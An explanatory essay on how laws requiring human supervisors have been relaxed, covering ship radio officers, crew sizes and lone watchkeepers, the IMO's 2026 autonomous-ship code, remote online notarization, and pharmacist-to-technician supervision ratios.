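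A US law of 1910 required a radio and a skilled operator on ships carrying 50 or more people. In July 1912 Congress raised this to two operators, one of whom had to be on duty whenever the ship was under way. On cargo ships, the second could be any crew member able to recognize a distress call. The first international convention on safety at sea, signed in London in 1914, also required a continuous radio watch, but the First World War kept it from taking full effect.

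A continuous radio watch took two or three operators working in shifts. From the late 1920s, regulators accepted a cheaper method, the auto alarm, a receiver that rang a bell when it detected a special series of long dashes. A cargo ship with an auto alarm could carry one operator, who listened for eight hours a day and slept near the bell. The alarm covered the other sixteen hours, decades before ships used satellites.

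### The satellite distress system

Morse distress calls had a range of a few hundred miles at best, so a ship in trouble needed another ship nearby with someone listening. The Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, which governments adopted in 1988 and phased in between 1992 and February 1999, sends the alert to shore instead. An officer holds down a button, and the radio digitally transmits the ship's identity and position. A rescue center receives the alert, by satellite if the ship is far out, and asks nearby ships to help. If the ship sinks before anyone can press the button, a beacon floats free and sends an alert automatically.

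Deck officers can learn to use this equipment in a short course. Repairs were a more serious obstacle to removing the radio officer, who had usually maintained the ship's electronics. The new rules let owners of ocean-going ships choose two of three precautions: duplicate equipment, maintenance ashore, or a technician on board. Owners who chose the first two no longer needed a specialist at sea.

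American owners had to wait longer, because the Communications Act still required large US cargo ships to carry a Morse station and a radio officer, regardless of their other equipment. Owners asked the Federal Communications Commission for exemptions, which the radio officers' unions opposed. The commission could mostly exempt only ships that stayed near land, so the owners needed Congress to change the law. Section 206 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended the requirement for any ship once the Coast Guard had determined that its new equipment worked.

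The new system's main fault has been false alerts, which by most counts make up more than nine in ten of all alerts. Morse operators seldom sent an SOS by accident, but people now set off alerts by pressing the wrong button during a test or knocking a beacon off its mount. If 95 percent of alerts are false, a rescue center must check an average of 20 to find one emergency. Rescue centers can dismiss many false alerts by telephoning the beacon's owner, but only if the owner has registered it.

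Automatic equipment can also depend on a step that people forget. When the ferry Estonia sank in the Baltic in 1994, killing 852 people, its beacons floated free but sent no signal because nobody had switched them on. Still, satellite beacons have helped rescuers find tens of thousands of people since 1982, including many on small boats that never had a radio officer. The explanation that the role had become unnecessary fits the radio officer about as well as it fits the locomotive fireman, because the technology came before the job was cut and did the most important part of it better.

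### How crews shrank from 45 to 21

A typical American steamship of the 1960s had a crew of 45, including a radio officer, according to the National Research Council's *Crew Size and Maritime Safety*, a 1990 study commissioned by the US Coast Guard. Most of the other jobs disappeared before the radio officer's, as machines and shore workers took over the tasks. Automatic boiler controls cut three firemen from the crews of US ships in 1964. Containers eliminated most of the crew's cargo handling, and better paint reduced chipping and repainting. Owners eliminated the relief helmsman partly by putting a toilet and drinking water on the same deck as the wheel.

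| Period | Ship | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | US steamship | 45 |
| About 1970 | US fleet average | low 30s |
| 1983 | Japanese legal standard for newly automated ships | 18 |
| Late 1980s | US motor ship | 21 |
| Late 1980s | Japanese "Pioneer" ship | 11 |
| 2020s | Typical large container ship | about 20 to 25 |

Japan reduced its crews in planned steps. It tried 18-person crews on new ships from 1981 and wrote them into law in 1983, then did the same with crews of 16. In 1987 it began trials on seven ships with crews of 11, which had no separate radio officer. Four officers had both deck and engine training, and four other crew members could work anywhere on the ship. The National Research Council thought this history gave reason for confidence that well-managed reductions need not compromise safety. But the governments running the trials were not neutral judges, because they also wanted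 their fleets to compete.

Cost and labor supply explain much of the timing of crew cuts. European owners made their first large cuts after the war because they could not find enough seafarers, and they cut again in the 1980s because freight markets were depressed. Crews on large ships have shrunk much less since then, although automation has kept improving. Dropping one more low-paid seafarer saves little compared with the cost of running a big ship, and someone still has to moor it, maintain it and fight fires.

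### Safe manning and the choice of flag

The international safety convention requires each ship to have enough crew, but no international rule sets a number. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping regulator, publishes principles for deciding what is enough. The owner proposes a crew, and the country where the ship is registered (the flag state) approves it in a minimum safe manning document.

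Shipowners can choose the country where they register a ship, whereas a railroad cannot escape the Federal Railroad Administration's rule by registering its trains abroad. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping tonnage, though few of the owners are based there. These countries earn fees from each ship, so a registry that requires larger crews than its rivals risks losing business.

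A ship's flag can make a large difference to its crew costs. American President Lines had container ships designed for crews of 11, but under US law and union contracts they sailed with 21. Seafarers spend long periods on leave, so filling each place on board takes about two employees. If each employee cost $75,000 a year, the ten extra places would have cost $1.5 million a year per ship. Owners often kept the US flag because US law reserves domestic routes and much government cargo for American ships.

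US law set a minimum crew size, but it also split the crew into deck and engine departments and barred crew in one from working in the other. It required three watches, although many engine crew no longer stood watches. The National Research Council called these rules outdated and wanted Congress to let the Coast Guard revise them. For years the law had mattered little, because union contracts set crews at up to twice the legal minimum. In the late 1960s contracts began to settle at the minimum, which left the law as the main protection for the remaining jobs.

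The Coast Guard could not impose American crew sizes on foreign ships in American ports. It accepted the flag state's decision on crew size unless a ship clearly violated that decision, so ships entered with crews that would have been illegal under the US flag. A port state can check whether a ship has the crew listed in its manning document, but it seldom challenges the document.

### What the 1990 study could measure

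Ships became safer while crews shrank. The share of the world's ships lost each year fell from about 0.65 percent in 1970 to 0.32 percent in 1988, and injuries per seafarer on US ocean-going ships fell by more than 40 percent. But equipment also improved and inspections became stricter in those years, and the National Research Council could not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of crew size.

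None of the main accident databases could be searched by crew size. The Coast Guard's paper form had a space for the number of people on board, but the number was missing from more than a quarter of reports. The researchers looked up 51 ships belonging to companies known for small crews and found 13 accidents in 448 ship-years. They had no comparable figure for ships with larger crews, and they suspected that many accidents outside US waters went unreported.

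The best comparison came from one company, which cut crews on its 16 container ships from 34 to 21 over six years. The injury rate per crew member stayed about the same, so total injuries would have fallen by nearly 40 percent with fewer people on board. This is good evidence that the remaining crew did not get hurt more often, but it does not show whether the ships were more likely to collide or run aground, the main danger of a tired or missing lookout.

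The trade magazine MarineLink reported the result under the headline *Study Finds No Causal Link Between Crew Size And Maritime Safety*. The headline is accurate but easy to misread, because the available data could not have revealed a link even if one existed. Union officials had told the researchers that two-person watches left an inadequate lookout, and the study did not refute them.

### Fatigue and the lone watchkeeper

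Fatigue is the strongest argument against very small crews. At the time of the study, US courts read the law as setting no upper limit on a seafarer's hours. International rules now require at least 77 hours of rest a week, which allows 91 hours of work. Many small coastal ships have only two officers to keep watch, the master and a mate, who alternate every six hours. Each spends 84 hours a week on watch, which leaves seven hours within the limit for paperwork, cargo and entering port. It is hard to see how they can do all this in that time, and they have a strong incentive to falsify their records.

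The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) examined the results of such schedules in its *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* (2004), which reviewed more than 60 collisions, near collisions, groundings and contacts involving merchant ships from 1994 to 2003. A third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. Two-thirds of the ships in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout, and a third of all the accidents at night involved a lone watchkeeper.

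Those figures do not by themselves show how dangerous it is to keep watch alone, because the study covered only ships that had accidents or near misses. If a third of all ships had a lone watchkeeper at night, those ships would be expected to have a third of the night accidents even if keeping watch alone added no risk. The individual cases are more persuasive, because when a lone officer falls asleep, the ship keeps its course until it hits something, and a second person on the bridge could wake him.

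The investigators blamed the practice of sailing with only two watchkeeping officers and wanted the UK to take the problem to the IMO. The UK could have required a third officer on British ships, but owners could have registered their ships in another country and kept sailing the same coast. The IMO revised its manning principles in 2011 and again set no minimum number.

Governments did agree on international rules that have required many ships since 2009 to have a bridge watch alarm, which the officer on watch must reset every few minutes. If the officer does not, the alarm sounds on the bridge and then wakes others. It does the same job as the alerter in a locomotive cab and costs far less than another officer, but a crew can turn it off. When the cargo ship Danio ran aground off northeast England in 2013, its only watchkeeper was asleep and the alarm was off.

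International rules allow an officer to be the only lookout in daylight, but not at night. Yet MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) reports that, of the 81 collisions, groundings and contacts MAIB had investigated since the alarm became mandatory, 20 involved a lone watchkeeper in darkness or poor visibility, a disabled alarm, or both. The requirement for a lookout has thus weakened through lack of enforcement, because nobody ashore can easily check who is on a ship's bridge at night.

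After several serious collisions in 2024, MAIB called for a reassessment of how people keep watch. According to the Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025), MAIB observed that "humans do not make good monitors" and often avoid using alerts that would warn them of danger. This is as much a reason for better automation as for a second lookout. It is also a problem for any plan that relies on a human to supervise a ship that steers itself.

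### The code for autonomous ships

The IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. It took effect on July 1 but is not mandatory, so each flag state decides whether to apply it. The code, in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), is meant to provide the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

Every ship under the code should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and can intervene when necessary. The master may work from a control center ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. An owner therefore could not keep a few mechanics on the ship and move the master to an office ashore. Read literally, the rule would also forbid an uncrewed ship from picking up survivors, although under another chapter it should accommodate them and let them talk to the control center.

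Command may pass between masters during a voyage, but only one person may hold it at a time, and the new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The master must approve the voyage plan before the navigation system uses it. Crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions where appropriate, and override it, and they should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control. These provisions address the main causes of nominal oversight more directly than most older crew rules did.

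The code does not set a supervision ratio. One control center may run several ships, but each ship needs its own manning document, and every flag state involved must approve the staffing plan. The code does not expressly prevent one person from being master of several ships. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over, so a master with five ships would need someone to take over the other four. Flag states will decide the limit on the number of ships, and they will face the same competition for business as they do over ordinary crews. As a safeguard, a ship that changes flag loses its autonomous-ship certificate until the new flag state is satisfied that it complies with the code.

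Governments plan to gather experience before making the code binding. The committee ran out of time to design this trial phase in May and postponed the work to its December 2026 session. It aims to adopt a mandatory code by July 1, 2030, with entry into force on January 1, 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Several delegations called this timeline unrealistic and proposed 2036, and the Cook Islands asked what would happen to seafarers from developing countries, according to the IMO. Japan has already run trials with four ships and two control centers, and Polaris Shipping is evaluating an "unmanned bridge" for the open ocean, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*.

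## Notaries and the requirement to sign in person

A notary public is a person the state authorizes to witness signatures on documents such as deeds, powers of attorney and affidavits. According to *Remote Electronic Notarization*, a background page from the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS), the notary confirms the signer's identity and makes sure that they understand the document and that nobody is forcing them to sign. The notary does not check whether the document is fair or its contents are true.

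States traditionally required the signer to appear in person. A notary in the room could compare the signer's face with an identity card, notice a relative answering for an elderly signer, and ask the relative to leave. The notary could also testify if someone later denied signing.

A notary who certifies the signature of someone who never appeared can go to prison. In Alabama, doing so with intent to defraud is a felony, according to Limestone County's *Summary of Alabama Revised Notary Public Act* (2023). The state's notary statute, reprinted in the Alabama Legislature's *HB426* (2026), describes a notary as "not an insurer" but requires honesty, skill and reasonable diligence, so a careful notary fooled by an excellent fake ID may owe nothing. A forged deed generally transfers no ownership, so the true owner keeps the land and the buyer or the buyer's title insurer bears the loss.

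### How a remote notarization works

The details of remote online notarization vary by state, but the usual steps are:

1. The signer uploads the document to a company's platform and answers questions drawn from credit and public records, such as which of five streets they once lived on.
2. The signer photographs an identity card, and software checks its format and security features.
3. The notary joins a live video call, compares the signer's face with the card, asks about understanding and willingness, and watches the signer sign electronically.
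4. The notary adds an electronic signature and seal, which reveal any later change to the document.
5. The notary or the platform stores a recording of the call for several years.

The identity questions are the weakest step. Under a common standard, the signer has two minutes to answer at least four of five multiple-choice questions correctly, each with at least five choices. Someone guessing at random would pass less than 1 percent of the time. But a thief who had bought the owner's personal data and had a 90 percent chance of knowing each answer would pass 92 percent of the time. An honest signer with an 80 percent chance of remembering each answer would fail about a quarter of the time.

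The recording is the biggest improvement over paper notarization, because a court can watch the signing instead of relying on the notary's memory. Arizona's legislators seem to have accepted it as a substitute for physical evidence. *Senate Bill 1479* (2026) was written to require people who sign deeds to leave a thumbprint in the notary's journal. According to an Arizona Legislature summary written before final passage, the bill exempts remote signings if the recording shows the signer's identification and the notary keeps the recording for at least seven years.

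### From Virginia to almost every state

In 2011, Virginia became the first state to allow remote notarization. Montana followed in 2015, and Nevada and Texas in 2017. Twenty-two states allowed it when the pandemic began, and 48 did by 2025, according to the National Notary Association's *Paper, Pixels, and Policy* (2026).

States were already adopting these laws quickly before the pandemic, though people often credit it with their spread. About 18 states adopted them in the roughly two years before it, and 26 did in the five years after it began, when fewer states were left. By early 2018, mortgage bankers and title insurers had written a model bill, and NASS had adopted technical standards that states could copy. The pandemic made reluctant states try the idea. Many issued emergency orders, and most later let them expire or replaced them with permanent laws, according to the National Notary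 Association's *Remote Online Notarization* (2012, since updated).

NASS now counts 47 states and the District of Columbia, which matches the association's 48 if that figure includes the District. NotaryLive, which sells remote notarization, counts 49 states, all except California. That count appears to be wrong, because Georgia's legislature rejected remote notarization in April 2026. Totals also depend on whether they include Alabama and Connecticut, which allow signing by video only on paper documents.

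Georgia's remote notarization bill failed on a 26–26 vote in the state senate, according to GBA's *Happenings at the State Capitol* (2026), a Georgia Bankers Association newsletter. Legislators had added penalties for practicing law without a license in real estate deals, and banks feared the penalties could apply to them. Georgia requires a lawyer to handle the closing of a house sale, so the penalties would have protected lawyers' work. The bankers' stated objection did not concern the safety of signing by video.

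A state that forbids its own notaries to work by video can't do much to keep its residents signing in person, because the law of the notary's state decides whether a remote notarization is allowed (Motto, 2026, *Is Remote Online Notarization Legal and Available in All States?*). California did not let its notaries work remotely during the pandemic, but it recognized remote notarizations from other states, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2020). A Californian could stay at home and use a notary in Nevada. Signers can choose a notary's state much as shipowners choose a flag, so the main effect of a state's strict rules is that its notaries lose fees to notaries elsewhere.

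### California's law and the SECURE Act

California's remote notarization law, Senate Bill 696, took effect in 2024, but its main provisions depend on a state technology project due by January 1, 2030. Legislators have already tightened the rules with Assembly Bill 1977, which takes effect in January 2027, according to the National Notary Association's *New Notary Laws*. The mid-2026 version of the bill would have required platforms to pay $5,000 to register and give the state 30 days' notice before closing, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *Bill Tracking Report* (2026). The notice matters because a closing platform may hold the only recordings of thousands of signings.

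The federal SECURE Notarization Act would set minimum security standards for remote notarization, let every notary in the country perform it, and make states recognize each other's remote notarizations. The House passed versions in 2022 and 2023, but the Senate did not. Members of both chambers introduced it again in 2025, and by July 2026 it had not moved beyond its first committees. Like the rail crew bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before then. Its supporters probably see it as less urgent now that more states have passed their own laws.

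Trade associations for title insurers, mortgage bankers, realtors and life insurers endorsed the 2025 bill, according to Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Cramer Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Authorize Remote Online Notarizations Nationwide* (2025). All of these industries gain when customers can finish a transaction sooner, and platforms gain because they collect a fee for each signing. Opponents have included some notaries who worry about losing local work, lawyers who conduct closings, and officials concerned about fraud. State officials also have an interest in keeping their authority over notarization. The National Association of Secretaries of State takes no position on the merits of remote notarization, but in 2020 it reaffirmed that only the states should set standards for new forms of notarization.

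### Fraud in person and online

The fraud that most worries legislators is the sale of land by someone pretending to own it. In a typical case, the impostor offers an undeveloped lot through a website and never meets the realtor, according to the Alabama Securities Commission's *The Alabama Property Protection Act*. The real owner rarely visits the lot and may not learn of the sale for a long time.

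Remote notarization could make it easier to impersonate a property owner. An impostor abroad can try repeatedly without risking arrest in a notary's office, and can use software to put the owner's face on the video. But requiring a signature in person does not stop an impostor who fakes the notarization without going to a notary. The National Notary Association describes criminals using counterfeit or stolen notary seals to steal property, sometimes in the name of a real notary who knew nothing about it. A rubber stamp is easy to copy, while a forged electronic seal should fail verification if anyone checks it.

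In-person notarization has also failed when notaries did not do their job. Two notaries helped September 11 hijackers obtain false identity documents, according to the National Notary Association. In the foreclosure crisis, mortgage companies bypassed notarial procedures on as many as 10,000 affidavits a month, so oversight was nominal even though the paperwork showed a human witness. A single employee signing that many affidavits would have had about one minute for each, too little to read it.

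None of these cases shows which method has more fraud. A fair comparison would need the number of notarizations of each kind and the share that were fraudulent, but many states do not require notaries to keep a journal of paper signings. It would also have to compare similar transactions, because someone who owns a vacant lot in another state is more likely to sign remotely and is also a more attractive target for impersonation. Recordings of remote signings would also distort the count, because they make fraud easier to prove once someone suspects it.

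Title insurers pay for many of the forgeries that get through, so their support for remote notarization is some indirect evidence that it is not much worse than signing in person. The evidence is weak, because insurers also save money on closings and can refuse to insure a remote signing they distrust.

### What Alabama enacted

Alabama's 2026 law against property fraud does not ban remote notarization of deeds, although the title of the Alabama Legislature's *SB292* (2026) includes the words "to prohibit remote notarization of deeds for certain transactions". The Pennsylvania Association of Notaries repeated those words in its report. The only remote notarizations the act prohibits because of their purpose are those related to voting. The phrase in the title may be left over from an earlier draft.

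Since October 1, 2026, the act has required a remote notary to verify the signer's identity and judge whether the signer is competent and acting freely. The signer must be in the United States. That may keep out some foreign impostors, but it also excludes soldiers stationed abroad, a group that supporters of the SECURE Act often mention.

A remote notary must refuse to continue if the signer seems incompetent or under pressure. A notary who meets the signer in person may refuse in similar circumstances but does not have to. The National Notary Association's *AL Senate Bill 292* objects to this difference. The objection is reasonable, since a confused signer needs the same protection in either setting.

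A remote notary must also refuse to notarize if they become aware that the signer's image "appears to be artificially generated". The act does not require any software or training to detect such images. The rule will stop crude fakes, but not those good enough to escape the notary's notice. Unless platforms supply better tools, this check could become a formality.

The act's other checks may do more against fraud. Before closing a sale of certain mortgage-free property that is vacant or not occupied by its owner, the settlement agent must verify the seller's identity. Real estate agents and listing websites have similar duties in some cases. The House version also recommended that title agents handling remote closings choose a notary near the owner, so that a neutral person would be physically present, but the final act left this out. Legislators responded to fraud mainly by requiring more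 people to make checks, and they still let signers appear by video.

### Why the notary stayed and the room did not

The notary's fee was never much of a burden. Most states cap it at $5 to $10 for a paper notarization, which is at most 0.0025 percent of the price of a $400,000 house. Meeting in person usually costs more than the fee. If a signer's time is worth $30 an hour, an hour-long trip costs at least three times as much as the notary. A late signature can also delay the sale.

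Remote notarization often costs more than traditional notarization. Colorado lets notaries charge $25 for a remote notarization and $15 for a traditional one. Customers pay more to avoid the trip, so the savings came from ending the in-person meeting, and removing the notary as well would have saved little. Train conductors were different because their employers wanted to save the wage.

Remote notarizations carry higher fees than paper ones, but when a platform finds the customer, it collects the fee and passes only part of it to the notary. Paper fees have often lagged behind inflation. New York's $2 limit, set in 1991, would be nearly $5 if it had kept up, according to the National Notary Association.

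During the call, a remote notary must be in the state that commissioned them, but the signer can usually be somewhere else. A notary in a small Florida town can therefore serve customers across the country, and notaries near those customers lose the advantage of being close. This probably moves work from local notaries to those who sign up with platforms.

The National Notary Association says predictions that technology would make notaries obsolete never came true. It sells notaries insurance, so it has an interest in their survival, but remote notarization supports its view because each signing still takes a notary's attention for the length of a call. The number of notaries would be a poor measure of technology's effect, because many are bank or office employees who notarize only occasionally.

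Responsibility has become less clear. The notary is still the named witness, but much of the checking now happens on a platform that the notary did not build and cannot control or inspect. If the software accepts a fake identity card and the notary relies on the result, a court has to decide whether the notary was reasonably diligent.

Alabama's law and NASS's standards both keep a human notary on the call rather than letting software do the certifying. Some legislatures have stopped requiring a notary for particular documents. In 2026 Maryland repealed its requirement for a notarized bill of sale when certain used vehicles are transferred. From January 2027, Hawaii will let owners sign over a wrecked vehicle to their insurer electronically, without a notary. Instead of relying on a notary as a witness, Hawaii will require the insurer to cover any resulting claims against the county finance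 director, whose office issues vehicle titles.

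## Pharmacists who supervise technicians

A pharmacist supervises several technicians at once, whereas a notary attends to one signer at a time. US states have weakened the requirement for a pharmacist mainly by letting each one supervise more technicians.

### What the law reserves for a pharmacist

Before a drug reaches a patient, a pharmacist reviews the prescription and considers whether the dose makes sense, whether the drug could react badly with the patient's other medicines or trigger an allergy, and whether to call the prescriber. The pharmacist usually also checks that the bottle holds the right drug and answers the patient's questions.

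California's rules let pharmacy technicians take drugs from stock, count, pour and mix them, fill containers, and attach labels, according to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Licensing Committee Report* (2025). Technicians may do this work only under a pharmacist's direct supervision and control. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1503* (2025) bars them from any act that requires a pharmacist's professional judgment and makes the pharmacist responsible for what they do.

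### From one technician to no limit

When many states formally recognized pharmacy technicians in the late twentieth century, they set a supervision ratio, often one or two technicians per pharmacist. States have since raised or removed most of these limits.

*Pharmacy Technician Ratio Requirements* (Broughel and Yatsyshina, 2021), a survey for the free-market Mercatus Center, found that 18 states had no limit on the number of technicians per pharmacist in 2016, and 22 had none in 2020. By January 2026, 26 states and the District of Columbia had no limit, and four more states allowed at least six technicians per pharmacist, according to a task force report to the Minnesota Board of Pharmacy (2026).

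Fourteen states changed their ratios between 2016 and 2020. Broughel and Yatsyshina count nine that relaxed them, four that removed them and one, Tennessee, that tightened them. Tennessee lowered its basic limit from three technicians per pharmacist to two but still allowed four in some cases. The count may slightly understate tightening, because they put South Dakota among the nine although their table appears to show the state extending a limit from retail pharmacies to hospitals.

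Washington dropped its limit of three technicians per pharmacist and instead required the pharmacy's manager to schedule no more technicians than the pharmacists on duty can satisfactorily supervise. Like the FAA's workload test for flight crews, the new standard fits the rule's purpose better but is harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to argue about whether supervision was satisfactory instead of just counting technicians.

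During the pandemic, at least seven states raised or suspended their limits, or authorized increases. Other states have since made permanent changes. Arkansas now allows four support staff per pharmacist, according to the chain drugstores' trade association, NACDS (2025). Montana has eliminated its ratio.

### How many technicians one pharmacist can check

A hypothetical pharmacy shows what a technician-to-pharmacist ratio limits. Suppose each prescription takes six minutes of routine work, which a technician or the pharmacist can do, and two minutes of review and checking, which only the pharmacist can do. The pharmacist costs $65 an hour and a technician $20.

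| Technicians | Prescriptions per hour | Pharmacist's checking time for each | Labor cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 2 minutes | $8.67 |
| 1 | 15 | 2 minutes | $5.67 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 2 minutes | $4.67 |
| 3 | 30 | 2 minutes | $4.17 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.5 minutes | $3.63 |
| 6 | 60 | 1 minute | $3.08 |

A pharmacist can supervise up to three technicians without shortening the checks, because each added technician reduces the time the pharmacist spends counting pills. With three, checking fills the pharmacist's whole hour. Adding a fourth produces ten more prescriptions an hour than the pharmacist can check at the same pace, so either a queue builds up or each check shrinks to 90 seconds. The labor cost per prescription keeps falling beyond three technicians, so a pharmacy that considered only costs would have no reason to stop there.

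The limit of three depends on the assumptions. If vaccinations and phone calls took up 15 minutes of the pharmacist's hour, the pharmacist could properly check only 22 prescriptions, and even three technicians would be too many. But technicians who spend the day arguing with insurers add nothing for the pharmacist to check. According to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Licensing Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), a pharmacy executive at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, similarly suggested that the right ratio may differ between technicians who handle drugs and those who support safety programs.

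A ratio is therefore only a rough way to protect checking time, because it caps the number of technicians but not the number of prescriptions. A pharmacist with one technician can be as rushed as one with four if a manager pushes for speed. California also addresses speed directly in *Business and Professions Code section 4113.7*, which forbids chain pharmacies to set quotas for the work of pharmacists and technicians.

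### California's limit of three

Until 2026 California had one of the country's strictest limits on technicians per pharmacist. A pharmacist working alone in a community pharmacy could supervise one technician, and each additional pharmacist could supervise two. Chain pharmacies had lobbied for years to raise the limit. A 2024 bill to allow four technicians per pharmacist failed in a Senate committee.

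That year the California State Board of Pharmacy surveyed pharmacists and got more than 4,510 responses. Both managers and other pharmacists in outpatient pharmacies broadly agreed that one technician was not the right limit. Most favored two, according to the board's *New Issues identified by the Board in this Report* (2024).

Assembly Bill 1503 at first allowed a pharmacist to supervise four technicians. The United Nurses Associations of California, a health care union, objected that this might help chain drugstores fill prescriptions faster but would raise the risk of serious errors. It called the new burden "orders of magnitude greater" than the old one, which exaggerates a change from one technician to four. The Senate cut the number to three in September 2025 (California Legislature, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, 2025), and the governor signed the bill on October 1.

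The law now allows up to three technicians per pharmacist, so two pharmacists together can supervise six technicians, up from three. Staff who do only clerical work do not count toward the limit, and hospital inpatient pharmacies have a separate one. Every pharmacy must designate a pharmacist in charge, who chooses the ratio within the limit, and nobody else may interfere with that judgment.

This gives the decision to someone who knows the workload, but that person usually works for the company that wants to save money. The law also lets other pharmacists refuse to supervise "a second pharmacy technician" if doing so would interfere with their work, and it bars employers from retaliating. Legislators seem to have kept that wording from the old limit, so a pharmacist who can manage two technicians but not three has no equally clear right to refuse the third.

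### Minnesota's proposals to end the limit

Minnesota lets a pharmacist supervise up to three technicians, and a pharmacy may add one more if at least one technician there holds a national certificate. A pharmacy can also petition for a higher limit, which takes effect unless the board denies the petition within 90 days.

In January 2026 the task force of pharmacists and technicians recommended either ending the ratio or raising it to six. It cited safety technology and the many states with no limit. It also argued that no other medical profession faces such limits, but Medicare's payment rules cap how many anesthesia cases one doctor can direct at once.

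The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4966* (2026) went further than the recommendation. It would have deleted the limit from the statute and forbidden the board to set one by rule, so the board could not have restored the limit even if errors rose. Neither this bill nor its Senate companion got past a committee referral in the spring, according to FastDemocracy's *SF 5234* (2026) and its page on the House bill. Supporters will need new bills in 2027.

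### Technicians who check technicians

Pharmacies can also relieve the pharmacist by giving technicians part of the checking. In tech-check-tech, also called technician product verification, one technician fills an order and a second, specially trained technician confirms that it contains the right drug, strength and quantity. A pharmacist still reviews the prescription itself. In the hypothetical pharmacy, if the product check took 30 seconds of the pharmacist's two minutes, handing it over would let the pharmacist review 40 prescriptions an hour instead of 30 without spending less time reviewing each one.

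The practice of technicians checking each other's work began in hospitals. California allows it in hospitals with clinical pharmacy programs when technicians restock wards or fill single-dose packages. The Minnesota task force wants to allow it in every kind of pharmacy and says that it does not affect patient safety.

The main evidence is a 2011 review by Adams, Martin and Stolpe, which the task force cited. It covered 11 studies comparing technicians with pharmacists, mostly on hospital refills. Technicians averaged 99.6 percent accuracy and pharmacists 99.3 percent. Results varied between studies by more than that gap, so they do not show that technicians are better, but they make it unlikely that technicians are much worse at this task. One of the reviewers, Alex Adams, later ran Idaho's pharmacy board, which abolished its own ratio, so he was not neutral on the policy.

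It is less clear how far the result extends. The technicians had special training and knew they were being measured. In a hospital, a nurse also looks at the drug before giving it, whereas a drugstore customer takes the bottle home without that check. Later projects have tried the method in community pharmacies, but there is less evidence from those settings. None of these studies tested whether a technician could notice that a correctly filled prescription was wrong for the patient.

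Stanford's hospital pharmacy dispenses about 22,000 inpatient doses a day, so even a 0.1 percentage point difference in accuracy would affect about 22 doses daily.

Machines have also taken over some of the product check. A barcode scanner can confirm that a package matches the order. Kaiser Permanente, which runs 37 hospitals in California, told the board that such technology had halved its reported medication error rates. The figure is Kaiser's own and covers only errors that staff noticed and reported, but scanning is plainly good at catching one drug mistaken for another. The explanation that the role had become unnecessary is fairly convincing for this part of the pharmacist's job.

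### Checking from a distance

Kaiser's technicians also photograph vials and syringes as they prepare cancer drugs, and save the pictures in the patient's record. A pharmacist who can check photographs doesn't need to be in the building. In telepharmacy, a technician fills prescriptions at one site while a pharmacist elsewhere reviews them, examines images of the drug and label, and advises the patient by video.

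Telepharmacy suits towns too small to keep a pharmacist busy. If a town's pharmacy fills eight prescriptions an hour and each takes two minutes of the pharmacist's time, the pharmacist is busy for 16 minutes of the hour and could cover three such towns. California's board estimates that the state has more than 100 "pharmacy deserts", which it would define as underserved areas with no pharmacy within 50 road miles. Without telepharmacy, people in these areas may have no access to a pharmacist.

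There is little good evidence on errors. Friesner and colleagues compared remote sites in North Dakota with ordinary pharmacies in 2011 and found error rates of around 1 percent, somewhat higher at the remote sites. The pharmacies reported their own mistakes, so sites that recorded them more carefully would appear to have higher error rates. A pharmacist checking a photograph sees only what the technician put in front of the camera, while a pharmacist in the room might also notice an unlabeled tray or a technician skipping steps because of a long line.

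Regulators are nevertheless moving toward allowing remote work. The California State Board of Pharmacy has voted to start writing rules on remote processing, according to its publication *The Script* (2026), and the Louisiana Board of Pharmacy has considered letting technicians open prescription orders remotely.

Minnesota's task force unanimously proposed a change that could matter more than the ratio. Current rules require the supervising pharmacist to be in the same work area as the technician, to have "the ability to control" the technician, and to be responsible for what the technician does. The proposed wording keeps only the responsibility. It would suit a technician who handles insurance paperwork from home, but it could make oversight of a technician who mixes drugs nominal, because the pharmacist would be answerable for work they had no practical means of stopping.

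### The death of Emily Jerry

The best-known American case of a technician's error happened under a pharmacist's direct supervision. In 2006, two-year-old Emily Jerry was finishing cancer treatment at a Cleveland hospital when a technician prepared her chemotherapy in a salt solution more than 20 times the correct concentration. The pharmacist, Eric Cropp, approved it, and Emily died within days.

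Cropp lost his license, pleaded no contest to involuntary manslaughter and went to jail for six months. The technician faced no charges and had no license to lose, because Ohio did not yet license technicians. Cropp was present and legally accountable, but his check failed on a day when, by several accounts, the pharmacy was short of staff and had a backlog after a computer failure.

In 2009 Ohio enacted Emily's Law, which required technicians to pass a competency exam and a criminal background check. It did not limit how many technicians one pharmacist could supervise, and Ohio still had no such limit in 2020. Legislators treated the death as a training problem. That was a reasonable response to a technician's failure to recognize a dangerous solution, but it does not help a pharmacist who has too little time to check the technician's work.

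Emily's father started the Emily Jerry Foundation, which campaigns for stricter rules. In 2013 it protested that New Mexico had put thousands of residents at risk by eliminating its technician-to-pharmacist ratio. Its *2025 National Pharmacy Technician Initiative and Scorecards* (2025) grades each state's technician rules, using scores from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists. That society has also published model legislation for tech-check-tech, so a group can support both better training for technicians and more authority for them.

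### Workload, safety and jobs

Pharmacists who protested their workload did not always ask for lower ratios of technicians to pharmacists. In the fall of 2023, CVS pharmacists around Kansas City and Walgreens staff in several states walked out over understaffing. They wanted more help, including more technicians. A cap on technicians might have prevented a pharmacy from meeting that demand.

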